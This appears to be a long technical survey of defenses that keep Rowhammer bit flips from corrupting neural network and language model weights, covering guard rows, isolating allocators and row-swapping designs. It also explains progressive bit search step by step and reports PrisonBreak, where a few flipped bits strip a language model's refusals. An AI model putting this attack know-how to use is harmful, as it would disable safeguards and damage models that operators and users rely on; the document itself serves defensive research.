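GuardION, by van der Veen and colleagues, protects Android phones from Rowhammer attacks that use DMA buffers. Apps can request DMA buffers that bypass the processor's cache, so repeated reads go straight to the memory chip, which makes hammering easy. GuardION changes Android to put one guard row on each side of every contiguous piece of such a buffer. These guard rows surround the attacker's memory instead of the victim's, but provide the same separation.

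A row on these phones typically spans 64 KB, so a 4 KB buffer with its two guards takes up 192 KB. The total overhead is still small because DMA buffers make up little of a phone's memory. Across 22 benchmark apps, it averaged 2.2 MB and reached at most 46.2 MB. The apps ran 5.8% faster on average, although the worst case was 6.6% slower. The average speedup probably came from allowing large allocations again, which Google had restricted after an earlier attack and GuardION made safe.

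The second defense, ALIS, protects servers from attacks over the network. In *Throwhammer*, Tatar, Konoth and colleagues (2018) flipped bits on a server just by exchanging packets with it. They used remote direct memory access, which lets a network card read and write a program's buffers directly. ALIS is an allocator that places guard rows around these buffers.

ALIS reserves a stretch of memory and translates every page in it to a DRAM location. It rejects any row that it holds only in part, since another program may hold the rest. It uses the remaining rows at the edge as guards and places the buffer in the rows between them. ALIS then returns the unused pages to the operating system.

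Guard rows work only if any two pages that share one row share all their rows. Otherwise, a page that looks safe in one row could extend into an unprotected one. Tatar and colleagues prove that common processors meet this condition. With ALIS, long periods of hammering over the network caused no bit flips outside the buffers.

ALIS is a useful design to follow for protecting weights because it finds a row's actual neighbors and runs as a library, without kernel changes. However, it needs physical addresses, which Linux now hides from ordinary users. Like GuardION, it guarantees only one guard row on each side, so both designs would need wider guards today.

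### What guard rows cost

Suppose that memory repeats a pattern of k data rows followed by g guard rows. Each repetition takes up k + g rows, and g of them hold no data, so the share of memory lost is

g / (k + g).

One guard for each data row costs 1/2, or 50%. Two guards cost 2/3, or 67%, and four cost 80%.

A single unbroken block needs guards only at its edges. If it has N data rows and b guards at each edge, the share lost is

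2b / (N + 2b).

The number of guards stays the same however large the block is, so the relative cost falls as N grows.

For example, a server like the one Saxena and colleagues describe has 128 GiB of DDR4 memory in 128 banks, each with 131,072 rows of 8 KiB. A guard has to cover a whole global row, which in this server holds 128 × 8 KiB = 1 MiB.

A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits fills about 15,259 global rows, or 12% of the server's memory. The layout of the guards makes an enormous difference to the cost:

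| Layout | Guard rows | Memory lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 guard per data row | 15,259 | 14.9 GiB | 50% |
| 2 guards per data row | 30,518 | 29.8 GiB | 67% |
| 4 guards per data row | 61,036 | 59.6 GiB | 80% |
| One block, 1 guard at each edge | 2 | 2 MiB | 0.01% |
| One block, 2 guards at each edge | 4 | 4 MiB | 0.03% |
| One block, 4 guards at each edge | 8 | 8 MiB | 0.05% |

When the weights occupy a single block, an operator who is unsure whether the blast radius is two or four can assume four and reserve an extra 4 MiB. The relative overhead is high for a very small model, since even one that fits into a single global row needs four guard rows, but those rows take up only 4 MiB.

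### Why weights suit a guarded block

The operator can place guard rows around a model's weights once, because the weights have a fixed size that is known before loading and they stay in place until the server unloads the model. Most other programs would be hard to protect this way, since their memory grows, shrinks and scatters as they run.

Weights also rarely change during use, so the operator can repeat the loading-time checksum later to catch flips that got past the guards.

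Guard rows don't protect the rows inside the block from each other, so the block should contain only weights, not buffers that a user's requests could make the machine read repeatedly.

The block must also be contiguous. If the example model lay in 1,000 scattered pieces, each with two guard rows at each edge, it would need 4,000 guard rows and lose 21% instead of 0.03%. Saxena and colleagues cite a finding that server memory becomes fragmented within an hour of running workloads, so the operator should reserve the block when the machine starts. Loughlin and colleagues also take their guard pages out of use at startup, by extending Linux's mechanism for retiring faulty memory.

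The weights need to occupy contiguous rows, which contiguous addresses do not guarantee. On the Intel server that Loughlin and colleagues used, the memory controller fills 16 global rows from one range of addresses, the next 16 from another range, and then returns to the first. Weights that occupied only one range would have someone else's data beside them after every 16 rows. Two guard rows at each edge of every 16-row strip would take up 4/(16 + 4), or 20%, of the rows. Reserving both ranges for the weights avoids the need for these guards, but the operator has to know how addresses map to rows.

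### When row numbers don't match physical positions

The remapping of rows inside memory modules can also put guards in the wrong place. Loughlin and colleagues describe several forms of it.

Manufacturers and cloud operators replace faulty rows with spare ones. The memory controller keeps using the old row number, but the data goes into the spare row, which may be elsewhere in the bank. A repaired weight row could therefore lie outside the guard rows and next to an attacker's row, or an attacker's repaired row could lie next to the weights. In one study of server modules, about 0.15% of rows had moved this way.

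The remedy is to stop using every page that touches a repaired row. Loughlin and colleagues expect this to waste little memory, but the loss could be well above 0.15% because each page spreads over many banks and one repaired row can affect many pages. If repairs were scattered at random over the example server's 128 banks, about 17% of global rows would contain at least one repaired row. The weights could then occupy only the unaffected pages in their block.

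Finding the repaired rows is also difficult, since the module doesn't report them to the memory controller. An operator would need the manufacturer's records, or would have to hammer rows and see where bits flip.

Some manufacturers also scramble the order of rows. In the scheme that Loughlin and colleagues describe, the chip inverts the second- and third-lowest bits of the row number whenever the fourth-lowest is 1. Rows 0 to 7 stay in order, but rows 8 to 15 end up in the order 14, 15, 12, 13, 10, 11, 8, 9. If the weights end at row 7 and rows 8 and 9 are the guards, the row physically next to the weights is row 14, which an attacker might control.

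This scrambling never moves a row out of its group of eight, so the operator can use whole groups as guards. For the example model, the operator rounds the block up to 15,264 rows and leaves eight rows empty at each edge. The total loss is 21 MiB, or 0.14%.

DDR4 modules make two further changes, called mirroring and inversion. Mirroring swaps certain bits of the row number in every second rank (a set of chips that work together). Inversion flips certain bits of the row number for one half of each row. As a result, parts of the same numbered row can lie in up to four physical positions. Each group of eight rows stays together, but the groups next to it can change.

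Loughlin and colleagues faced this problem when they guarded a single global row on each processor socket. The row holds the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine may use. They reserved an aligned block of 32 rows, put the tables in row 12 (counting from 0) and left the other 31 empty. Under the rules above, row 12 can only end up at position 10, 12 or 20 within its block, so it always has at least ten guard rows on each side. The block uses 0.024% of memory. In a hammering test, bits flipped in unprotected rows but not in rows protected this way.

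A large block of weights needs more guards than the simple formula suggests, because mirroring and inversion can split it into several physical pieces. In DDR4, these changes apply to the lowest 11 bits of the row number separately from the higher bits, so an aligned group of 2,048 rows stays together, but its neighbors may change. A cautious operator could guard both ends of every such group. The rows at those ends are numbered differently for the two halves of a row, so this takes four sets of eight rows, or 32 out of 2,048. By this calculation, the example model would need eight groups with 256 MiB of guards in total, a loss of about 1.6%.

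The DDR5 standard removes this last complication by requiring modules to undo mirroring and inversion before the row number reaches each chip. Operators still have to account for repaired rows and any scrambling inside the chips.

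## Allocators that keep tenants in separate DRAM regions

Guard rows around a reserved block protect one model. On a machine with many tenants, an operator may want the same separation for everything in memory, including programs whose memory use changes as they run. The memory allocator, the part of the operating system that assigns page frames, can provide this separation. Researchers have built allocators that separate the kernel from user programs (CATT), one process from another (RIP-RH), virtual machines from each other (Siloz), or any sets of memory the operator chooses (Citadel).

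### Security domains and the distance between them

An ordinary allocator gives a program whichever free page frame is convenient. In a domain-aware allocator, every request for memory carries a label for the security domain it belongs to, and the label limits which frames the program can get. Let b be the blast radius, and let d be the distance in rows between two rows of a bank that hold data from different domains. The allocator has to ensure that

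d = 0 or d > b.

If d = 0, two domains share a single row. This is safe because opening a row restores the charge in all its cells, so a row cannot hammer itself. If the domains use different rows, the allocator can leave b guard rows between them. It can also put them in different subarrays, which are electrically separate, so flips don't spread from one to the other however wide the blast radius is. (Disturbance along a bank's columns is an exception.)

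This rule also weakens attacks that depend on reused page frames, such as the one by Abumandour and colleagues, because a frame the attacker frees stays reserved for the attacker's domain. The attacker could give up a whole region and hope the victim receives it, but would then hold no rows close enough to flip bits there.

Separating domains leaves memory unused in two ways. Guard rows hold no data, and a domain might not fill its reserved region, the rest of which no other domain is allowed to use. Larger regions need fewer guard rows but tend to leave more of the reserved memory unused.

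### CATT: separating the kernel from user programs

In *CAn't Touch This* (2016), Brasser, Davi and colleagues proposed two defenses for existing computers. B-CATT disables memory with weak cells. Saxena and colleagues consider this impractical because it would exclude over 90% of modern memory. G-CATT changes the allocator to divide physical memory into a kernel partition and a user partition, with at least one unused row between them. In later papers, "CATT" usually refers to G-CATT.

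The main purpose is to protect page tables, in which the kernel records the page frame behind each virtual address. A bit flip in a page table can map an attacker's address to somebody else's frame. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this breaks the isolation between programs even if the software has no bugs. The attacker could then write to a neural network's weights directly, without having to hammer them.

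CATT has almost no effect on speed, but it doesn't protect weights from a co-tenant's hammering. The weights and the attacker's data are both user memory, even when the tenants run in virtual machines, so CATT places them in the same partition.

Attackers have also found ways around CATT's protection of the system. Gruss and colleagues corrupted a cached program that grants administrator rights instead of attacking the kernel. Another attack uses buffers that the kernel shares with user programs, for example for video devices. These buffers lie in the kernel's partition, so a user program can hammer the kernel's rows by reading the buffers repeatedly. Half-Double also showed that a single unused row between the partitions is too narrow a gap.

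### RIP-RH: separating processes

*RIP-RH* (Bock, Brasser and colleagues, 2019) moved the isolation boundary so that it separates individual processes, where a co-tenant attack on weights would cross it. Each process gets its own physically isolated DRAM partition, so an attacker's process has no rows near those of the model server. Standard benchmarks ran 3.17% slower on the prototype.

According to Saxena and colleagues, RIP-RH assumes that a 4 KB page lies in a single DRAM row of one bank, so it doesn't fit current servers, where the allocator has to manage global rows.

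Giving each process its own partition also conflicts with sharing files. If two processes map the same weight file, its page frames can be in only one of their partitions, but both processes can read them. Each process therefore needs a private copy of the file.

### PTHammer: hammering through page tables

CATT and RIP-RH control which rows an attacker's program can read. PTHammer, an attack published in 2020, gets around this by making the processor open rows that the program cannot access.

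When a program reads from memory, the processor translates the virtual address into a physical one. It keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the translation isn't there, the processor reads the page tables, and if their contents aren't in its other caches either, it fetches them from DRAM, which opens the row that holds them. PTHammer repeatedly forces the attacker's own translations out of the caches, so each ordinary read of the attacker's memory also opens a page-table row, which becomes the aggressor.

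CATT keeps all page tables in the kernel partition, where they can lie next to each other, so hammering one can flip bits in another. RIP-RH separates processes' own data but leaves their page tables exposed in the same way. If a page table lay next to a model's weights, PTHammer could flip bits in the weights even if the attacker had no data nearby.

Saxena and colleagues therefore argue that every page-table page needs its own domain. One domain per process would not be enough, because attackers who flip bits in their own page tables can also gain access to other programs' memory. One 4 KB page-table page covers 2 MB of data, so a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights needs about 7,630 such pages, or about 15 if the data is stored in 2 MB pages. GPUs also have page tables, and *GPUBreach* (2026) describes Rowhammer attacks that gain higher privileges on them.

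### Siloz: whole subarrays for each virtual machine

Siloz is a hypervisor that gives every virtual machine its own subarrays. Loughlin and colleagues built it by modifying Linux and its KVM hypervisor. It works as follows:

1. **Find the subarray boundaries.** Memory modules don't report the size of their subarrays, but manufacturers can share it with cloud operators. An operator can also hammer rows and note where the attack fails. On the researchers' server, it failed at multiples of 1,024 rows, so each subarray had 1,024 rows.
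2. **Combine subarrays into groups.** A subarray group contains one subarray from each bank of a processor socket. With 192 banks and rows of 8 KiB, a group holds 192 × 1,024 × 8 KiB = 1.5 GiB. The memory controller can still spread each page over all the banks.
3. **Register each group as a memory node.** Linux already supports servers in which each processor has its own nearby memory, and can restrict a program to the memory of certain nodes. Siloz calculates at startup which pages belong to which group and registers every group as a node of this kind.
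4. **Reserve groups for a virtual machine.** An administrator assigns one or more groups exclusively to a virtual machine. All memory that the machine can access directly comes from these groups. The host keeps at least one group per socket for itself and for memory that virtual machines can reach only through the hypervisor.
5. **Protect the hypervisor's page tables.** Siloz puts these tables in the guarded global row described earlier, or relies on newer Intel and AMD processors to check them for errors. The hardware check detects a flip but doesn't prevent it, so an attacker might still be able to crash the virtual machine.

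Siloz also limits the damage from PTHammer. A guest operating system's page tables lie in its virtual machine's own groups, so hammering them can flip bits only in those groups. Hammering one of the hypervisor's page tables cannot flip bits in another, because those on one socket all share a row. The guard rows separate that row from everything else.

#### Performance and hammering tests

Loughlin and colleagues compared Siloz with unmodified Linux on an Intel server configured like those of a major cloud provider. They ran databases, a sorting program and two standard benchmark suites in a virtual machine with 160 GiB of memory. Average execution time and data throughput stayed within 0.5% of unmodified Linux. When they set the group size as if subarrays had 512 or 2,048 rows, the averages again changed by less than 0.5%. Small differences are expected because Siloz places memory when the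 virtual machine starts and does little afterwards.

The security test hammered memory from inside one subarray group, using a program that searches for patterns that defeat target row refresh. The server then ran for 24 hours so that its error checks could find any flips the test had missed. Bits flipped inside the group on all six memory modules, but none flipped outside it. The result applies directly to weights in another virtual machine, since it doesn't depend on which data the attacker wants to change.

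#### Limits of the design

Siloz depends on the physical layout of the memory. If the number of rows in a subarray isn't a power of two, the address changes inside DDR4 modules can split a page across a boundary. Siloz then has to use larger artificial groups with four guard rows at the start of each, and these rows take up between 0.39% and 1.56% of memory. On the test server, Loughlin and colleagues could guarantee isolation for only about a third of 1 GiB pages, and only by combining two groups. Pages of 2 MiB don't have this restriction.

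The number of subarrays in a bank limits the number of domains. The test server had 128 groups per socket, one of which belonged to the host, so it could isolate at most 127 virtual machines per socket. A virtual machine with 512 MiB of data would take up a whole 1.5 GiB group and leave 1 GiB of it unused.

This problem grows with the number of banks. With 1,024-row subarrays, a socket with twelve DDR5 channels of 64 banks each would have 6 GiB groups. Loughlin and colleagues note that an existing memory setting can halve the group size by spreading pages over fewer banks, and that large cloud providers already sell virtual machines in similar memory increments.

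Siloz doesn't protect a program's data from other programs in the same virtual machine. It may make Rowhammer attacks between those programs easier, because it packs the virtual machine's memory into fewer subarrays. A customer who runs untrusted code and a model server in the same virtual machine therefore needs another defense.

### Citadel: striped memory and small chunks

Most processes are much smaller than a subarray group. On ten research servers, Saxena and colleagues found an average of 108 background processes, of which 75 used no more than 32 MB each. Citadel therefore reserves memory in much smaller units and treats small and large domains differently. On a server with global rows of 1 MiB, it proceeds as follows:

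1. **Label each request.** The allocator identifies the domain that the memory is for. In the prototype, each Linux control group (a set of processes that the system manages together) is one domain.
2. **Put the first 12 MB in striped memory.** In this region, two guard rows follow every data row. Small domains can share a data row.
3. **Reserve chunks for the rest.** Once a domain outgrows the 12 MB limit, it gets chunks of 16 consecutive global rows. The first two rows are guards and the other 14 hold data.
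4. **Extend existing regions.** When a domain needs another chunk, Citadel first looks for a free one directly after a region that the domain already holds. The new chunk needs no guards of its own, because nothing has to separate a domain from itself.
5. **Release empty chunks.** When a domain frees all the pages in a chunk, Citadel can return it for general use. If this splits a region in two, the first two rows of the second part have to be free so that they can become guards.

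In the striped region, a 16-row chunk has room for only five data rows with their guards, so about 69% of it holds no data. But 256 page tables of 4 KB each fit into one data row. If all 128 GB of the server's memory were striped, it could hold more than 10 million 4 KB domains.

A chunk loses at most 2 of its 16 rows, or 12.5%. Saxena and colleagues tested several chunk sizes and found that 16 rows gave the lowest total overhead.

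#### The Linux prototype and its workloads

Saxena and colleagues added Citadel to Linux 5.15 with 1,600 lines of code, replacing the kernel's standard allocator. They tested it on a server with 128 GB of memory, using ten workloads built from standard processor benchmarks and programs that analyze large graphs. Each workload ran for two hours and kept starting new programs. The workloads used between 31 and 112 GB, and the largest had about 57,000 domains, most of them stand-ins for page-table pages.

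Citadel's overhead averaged 7.4% of the server's memory, or about 9.5 GB. Stranding accounted for 5.8 percentage points and guard rows for 1.6. The worst workload had an overhead of 15.8%. The most useful optimization was extending existing regions, without which the average overhead was about 13%. With four guard rows instead of two, the average rose to 9%.

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. Citadel appeared under a new title at the MICRO computer architecture conference in October 2025, according to dblp's *58th MICRO 2025* (2025). S3Wiki's *Citadel* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives an average of 7.2% for that version but marks its evidence as unverified. The difference from the preprint is too small to affect an operator's choice.

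Saxena and colleagues found that the memory allocator accounted for less than 1% of running time and concluded that Citadel doesn't reduce performance. This test is less direct than the one for Siloz, which compared the speed of whole programs. Citadel also doesn't support 1 GB pages, which some memory-intensive programs use to reduce the time spent on address translation.

#### The comparison with Siloz

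Saxena and colleagues also report that Siloz strands 33% of memory on average. They measured this by configuring Citadel to behave like Siloz, with groups of 512 MB, rather than by running the original Siloz software. This imitation could complete only five of the ten workloads, and the average covers only those five. On the workloads that every allocator could run, Citadel's overhead was 4.6 times lower than the imitation's.

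The comparison is informative for servers that isolate many processes, but it is of little use for judging Siloz on the large virtual machines that Loughlin and colleagues designed it for. Those virtual machines receive a fixed amount of memory when they start, so an operator can choose sizes that fill whole groups. The Citadel tests used processes, many of them far smaller than 512 MB.

#### What the average leaves out

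The 7.4% figure assumes that rows with consecutive numbers are physically adjacent. Citadel can handle the mirroring and inversion in DDR4 modules by treating four related global rows as a unit, but this makes the guard rows four times as large. Two of the eight units in each chunk are then guards, so the loss rises to 25%. Extending a region is also harder, because a chunk can have up to four physical neighbors and all but one must be free. Saxena and colleagues expect total overhead to approach 25% in this case.

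The prototype also lacks two parts of the design. It doesn't yet give page tables their own domains, so the researchers estimated the memory overhead by starting large numbers of dummy processes. And it disables memory sharing between processes. On average, less than 0.1% of pages were shared in the test workloads, but sharing would be much more common on a server where many tenants map the same model file.

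Citadel's security rests on a proof that different domains always either share a global row or have at least two guard rows between them. The proof holds only if the blast radius is no larger than two and the allocator has the correct map of the memory. Citadel's evaluation did not test this by hammering the memory. Siloz doesn't need to assume a blast radius, but it needs the correct subarray boundaries.

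### Costs for a language model

On the example server with 128 GiB of memory, the model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fills 15,259 global rows of 1 MiB. If subarrays have 1,024 rows, each subarray group holds 1 GiB, and Siloz needs 15 groups for the weights. These groups have 15,360 rows, which leaves 101 MiB for the operating system and working data of the model's virtual machine. That is probably too little, so the virtual machine would need at least one more group.

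Citadel's cost depends on how fragmented the memory is. In the worst case, no two of the model's chunks are adjacent. Each then holds 14 rows of weights, so the model needs 15,259 / 14, or about 1,090 chunks. Their 2,180 guard rows take up 2.1 GiB. In the best case, all chunks form one region with just two guard rows. The following table compares these cases, leaving aside page tables and the 12 MB that would start out in striped memory:

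| Arrangement of the weights | Units reserved | Memory without weights | Share of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siloz, 1 GiB groups | 15 | 101 MiB | 0.08% |
| Citadel, one unbroken region | 954 | 5 MiB | 0.004% |
| Citadel, no adjacent chunks | 1,090 | 2.1 GiB | 1.7% |
| Citadel, no adjacent chunks, 4 guard rows | 1,272 | 5.0 GiB | 3.9% |
| Citadel, no adjacent chunks, mirrored and inverted rows | 636 | 5.0 GiB | 3.9% |
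| Citadel, entirely in striped memory | 3,052 | 32.8 GiB | 25.6% |

Loading the model soon after the machine starts, before memory becomes fragmented, should bring Citadel close to its best case. Isolating a large model therefore adds little overhead with either allocator, and the operator can choose based on what else runs on the server.

Citadel wastes less memory than Siloz on small models. In the format that Tol and colleagues attacked, the image classifier ResNet50 fills 5,750 pages, or about 22.5 MiB. A Siloz group reserved for that model alone would be 98% empty. Citadel would use about 54 MiB with its standard settings, most of it for the 12 MB in striped memory.

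Neither allocator eliminates the extra memory that private copies need. Ten tenants with their own copies of the language model would need 150 Siloz groups, but the server has only 128. Eight copies would fit, leaving eight groups for the host and everything else the tenants run.

### Which memory belongs in one domain

The simplest choice is one domain per tenant, containing the weights, the server process and its working data. This stops other tenants from hammering the weights and works with both Siloz and the Citadel prototype. It does not protect against attacks from inside the domain, which could come from untrusted plug-ins that the tenant runs next to the model, or from users whose requests make the server read the same buffer very often. Tatar and colleagues flipped bits on a server through network traffic alone.

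A stricter arrangement puts the weights in their own domain and keeps request buffers, network memory and other programs outside it. The server process still has to read the weights, but ordinary inference opens their rows far too rarely to flip bits. A server that produces ten tokens per second and reads every weight from memory once per token passes over the weights less than once per 64-millisecond refresh window. An 8 KiB row holds 128 lines of 64 bytes, so even if the memory controller reopened the row for each line, one pass would open it only 128 times, well below Rowhammer thresholds, which are in the thousands.

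An attacker who takes over the server process can ignore this pattern and read selected weight rows often enough to flip nearby bits. A separate domain for the weights therefore protects against harmful requests and neighboring programs, but not malicious code with direct access to the weights.

This arrangement takes extra work with the existing allocators. Citadel's design lets programs request a separate domain for particular data, but the prototype doesn't support this because it would require changes to both the kernel and the programs. With Siloz, an operator could run the model server in one virtual machine and the software that receives requests in another, though each would need at least one subarray group. The two virtual machines would exchange only prompts and answers. The model server's network buffers would still share its domain, but outside users could no longer send traffic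 to them directly.

If several tenants can map the domain that holds shared weights, each of them can open its rows and hammer the rows nearby. Guard rows around the domain don't prevent this. Saxena and colleagues propose moving every shared page into striped memory, where guard rows surround each data row. A tenant could then read the shared weights as often as it liked without flipping bits in them.

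For the example model, a striped copy would occupy 47.7 GiB, compared with 14.9 GiB for a private copy without guards, so sharing would save memory only with four or more tenants. This part of Citadel also exists only as a design. The single server process described earlier uses less memory and gives tenants no direct access to the rows.

### Testing and availability

The four allocators differ mainly in which boundary they protect and how well their developers tested it:

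| Allocator | What it separates | Reported cost | Protection of weights from another tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATT | Kernel and user memory | Almost no slowdown | None, since both tenants use the user partition |
| RIP-RH | Processes | 3.17% slowdown | Intended, but it conflicts with common memory layouts and is open to PTHammer |
| Siloz | Virtual machines | Average speed within 0.5%; stranding depends on machine size | Yes, with hammering tests on six modules |
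| Citadel | Any chosen domains | 7.4% of memory on average, possibly near 25% with complex row numbering | Yes by design, without a hammering test |

None of the four publications tests its allocator against an attack on model weights. This gap is minor for Siloz, because its hammering test checked for bit flips anywhere outside the attacker's group. A test on real memory would be more valuable for Citadel, ideally one that combined PTHammer with fragmented memory and a model server under load.

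Operators cannot simply switch these protections on. In 2023, Loughlin and colleagues knew of no deployment of CATT or RIP-RH. Siloz and Citadel are research versions of Linux 5.15 that are not part of the standard kernel. Siloz is closer to practical use because its code is public, two of its developers worked at Microsoft, and it fits the way large clouds already assign memory. No cloud provider has announced that it runs either system, so a customer who needs this separation now would have to rent a whole physical server or ask the provider how it places virtual machines in memory.

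## Relocating or refreshing the most sensitive weight rows

Guard rows and allocators protect all of a model's weights, but the operator needs control over large stretches of memory to use them. A less demanding approach is to protect only the rows where a bit flip would do the most harm. The memory controller or operating system can move these rows to safer locations or refresh them before any bits flip. The difficulty is predicting which bits an attacker would choose.

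### Ranking bits by the damage they can do

The standard ranking method is progressive bit search. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced it to attack image classifiers with 8-bit weights, and defenders now use it to decide what to protect.

The search starts from the network's loss L, a number that rises as the outputs get worse. An 8-bit weight w consists of the bits b₇ to b₀ and a scale s that its whole layer shares:

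w = s × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀)

Ordinary training software can calculate ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. The chain rule turns this into a gradient for each bit:

∂L/∂bᵢ = s × cᵢ × ∂L/∂w

Here cᵢ is the bit's factor in the first formula, so it is −128 for b₇ and 64 for b₆. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 should raise the loss if its gradient is positive, and changing it from 1 to 0 should raise the loss if its gradient is negative. The search skips flips that would lower the loss.

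In the earlier example, the computer stores the weight 0.05 as 5 (00000101) with a scale of 0.01. If ∂L/∂w is −2, the sign bit's gradient is 0.01 × (−128) × (−2) = 2.56. The bit is 0, so flipping it should raise the loss by about 2.56. The next bit has a gradient of −1.28 and is also 0. Setting it to 1 would lower the loss, so an attacker would not flip it.

These values are rough, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a bit flip can be a large one. The search therefore tests its best candidates before choosing one:

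1. **Rank the bits in each layer.** The bit with the largest gradient becomes that layer's candidate.
2. **Try each candidate.** The search flips it, measures the loss on a small sample of images and flips it back.
3. **Keep the worst flip.** The candidate that raised the loss most stays flipped.
4. **Repeat.** The search recalculates all gradients for the damaged network and looks for the next bit.

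Rakin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes, by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Larger networks needed similarly few targeted flips, with 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 and 17 for AlexNet, which has 489 million bits.

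A layer's position can greatly affect how much damage bit flips do. In the classifier VGG16, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to random guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Protecting only the early layers may not be enough for ResNet models, where the search picked bits from all over the network.

The result also depends on the sample of images. In five runs on an 8-bit ResNet-32, Rakin and colleagues needed from 8 to 31 flips. A defender who runs the search once may therefore get a different list from the attacker's.

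### How few flips a language model needs

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) showed that between 5 and 25 bit flips can remove a language model's trained refusal to answer harmful requests, although researchers had expected language models to tolerate flips better because they have so many weights. Across ten open models, the altered versions complied with 80 to 98% of such requests and otherwise worked much as before. The team did this to five models on a real graphics card, using only two weak cells in the card's memory.

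In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In the usual 16-bit format, a single bit flip reduced accuracy on two standard tests to zero in every model. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would miss it.

Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 bits per model where flipping any one pushed accuracy on a test of general knowledge below random guessing. They tried only 100 candidates in each round of the search, so the true counts are probably higher. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) also reports harmful single flips, in models stored in the .gguf file format.

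Search methods differ in which bits they identify as most harmful. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* and found that the damage from one flip varied with the method that selected it, both in language models and in models that add image input to them. Some flips made a model repeat the same text whatever the input. A defender who relies on one method could miss bits that another would find.

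### DNN-Defender: swapping rows inside the memory

*DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) protects sensitive weights by repeatedly moving them to other rows. It assumes an attacker who knows the model, the protection and the physical position of every row, and who follows the weights each time they move.

To decide which rows to move, the defender runs progressive bit search on a copy of the model until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. The defender records the flipped bits, restores them and searches again, skipping every bit already recorded. Each round adds the next most harmful set of bits. The rows that contain recorded bits become target rows.

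The swap relies on RowClone, a technique that copies a whole row to another row of the same subarray in under 100 nanoseconds, without sending the data to the processor. It works by opening the two rows in immediate succession. One row in the subarray serves as temporary storage, and the swap then takes four steps:

1. The memory controller picks a random row and copies its data to the reserved row.
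2. It copies the target row's data to the random row's old position.
3. It copies the random row's data from the reserved row to the target's old position.
4. It copies the victim row on the aggressor's other side to the reserved row. This refreshes that row, although it holds no listed bits.

In the design conference version, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain that the last step of each swap also serves as the first step of the next. Each further swap therefore needs three new copies, which take 90 nanoseconds each, or 270 nanoseconds together.

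Copying a row opens it, which restores the charge in its cells, so the attacker has to start hammering again. This refresh seems to provide most of the protection against an attacker who can track where the weights move, while the new location matters more against one who can't.

#### The time limit

All target rows in a bank have to move before the attacker can reach the Rowhammer threshold. If T is that threshold and t is the time needed to open a row once, the largest number of swaps that fit is

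T × t / 270 nanoseconds.

The number of rows DNN-Defender can protect is proportional to the threshold. For memory with 16 banks, Zhou and colleagues calculate a limit of about 28,000 rows at a threshold of 4,000 openings, but only 7,000 at a threshold of 1,000. At the limit, the swaps would take up as much of each bank's time as the hammering does, so an operator would want to protect far fewer rows.

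A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fills about 1.95 million rows of 8 KiB, so 28,000 rows would cover 1.4% of it. The operator has to choose which weights to protect because the hardware can't relocate or refresh all of them fast enough.

#### Accuracy under attack

Zhou and colleagues tested DNN-Defender on an 8-bit ResNet-20. Without protection, 20 flips reduced the model's accuracy from 91.71% to 10.90%. With DNN-Defender, accuracy was still 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. With SHADOW, an older design that shuffles rows within a subarray, accuracy was 88.80% after 985 attempted flips.

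The perfect score follows largely from the setup. The defender had protected as many bits as the attacker tried to flip, and the simulation assumed that every swap succeeded. ResNet-20 is also so small that its 2.2 million bits would fit into 34 rows. A list of 1,150 bits probably touches nearly all of those rows, so protecting them amounts to protecting the whole model.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated that an attacker would need about 1,180 days to break the defense at a threshold of 4,000, compared with 894 days for SHADOW. They estimate 0.02% extra chip area and report no loss of memory capacity. The area figure appears to leave out the reserved row, which would take up 0.1% of a subarray with 1,024 rows. After a swap, the memory controller also has to send requests for the weights to their new row. Other row-swapping designs keep a table to do this, but Zhou and colleagues don't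 include one in their overhead.

### DRAM-Locker: blocking the rows beside the weights

*DRAM-Locker* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), from largely the same team, leaves the weights where they are and blocks access to the rows next to them. The memory controller keeps a table of locked row addresses in 56 KB of fast memory and checks every read and write against it. If a request for a locked row lacks permission to unlock it, the controller skips the request. The row never opens, so the attacker can't use it for hammering.

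When a program legitimately needs data in a locked row, the controller uses three row copies and a buffer row to swap that data into an unlocked row, where the program can read it. After about 1,000 further reads and writes, the controller locks the data again.

Zhou and colleagues lock the neighbors instead of the weights because programs read weights so often that constant unlocking would slow the model down. They add that these frequent reads refresh the weights and make flips unlikely, but ordinary inference reads them far too rarely to have that effect. About 620,000 row openings fit into 32 milliseconds, so an attacker can open each of two rows 4,800 times in about half a millisecond. A language model that produces 50 tokens per second reads each weight from memory only once every 20 milliseconds, which is 40 times as long as the attacker needs.

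The neighbors of a weight row usually hold other weights of the same model. If no other tenant can read the weight file, an attacker has no access to those rows, and only the rows at the edges of the weight block need locks. The rows that DRAM-Locker locks then work like guard rows that can still store data. If tenants share the file, the rows inside the block need locks too, and the model server has to wait for swaps before it can read its own weights.

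The table's size also limits the number of locks. The simulated memory holds 32 GB, or about 4.2 million rows of 8 KB, so each row address takes 22 bits. The 56 KB table therefore holds at most about 20,900 addresses. If flips can reach two rows away, each sensitive row needs four locked neighbors, so the table can protect about 5,200 isolated rows.

#### When swaps fail

Row copies can fail because no two memory cells are exactly alike. In 10,000 simulated trials, Zhou and colleagues found that no swaps failed when components were identical, 0.14% failed when components varied by up to 10%, and 9.6% failed when they varied by up to 20%.

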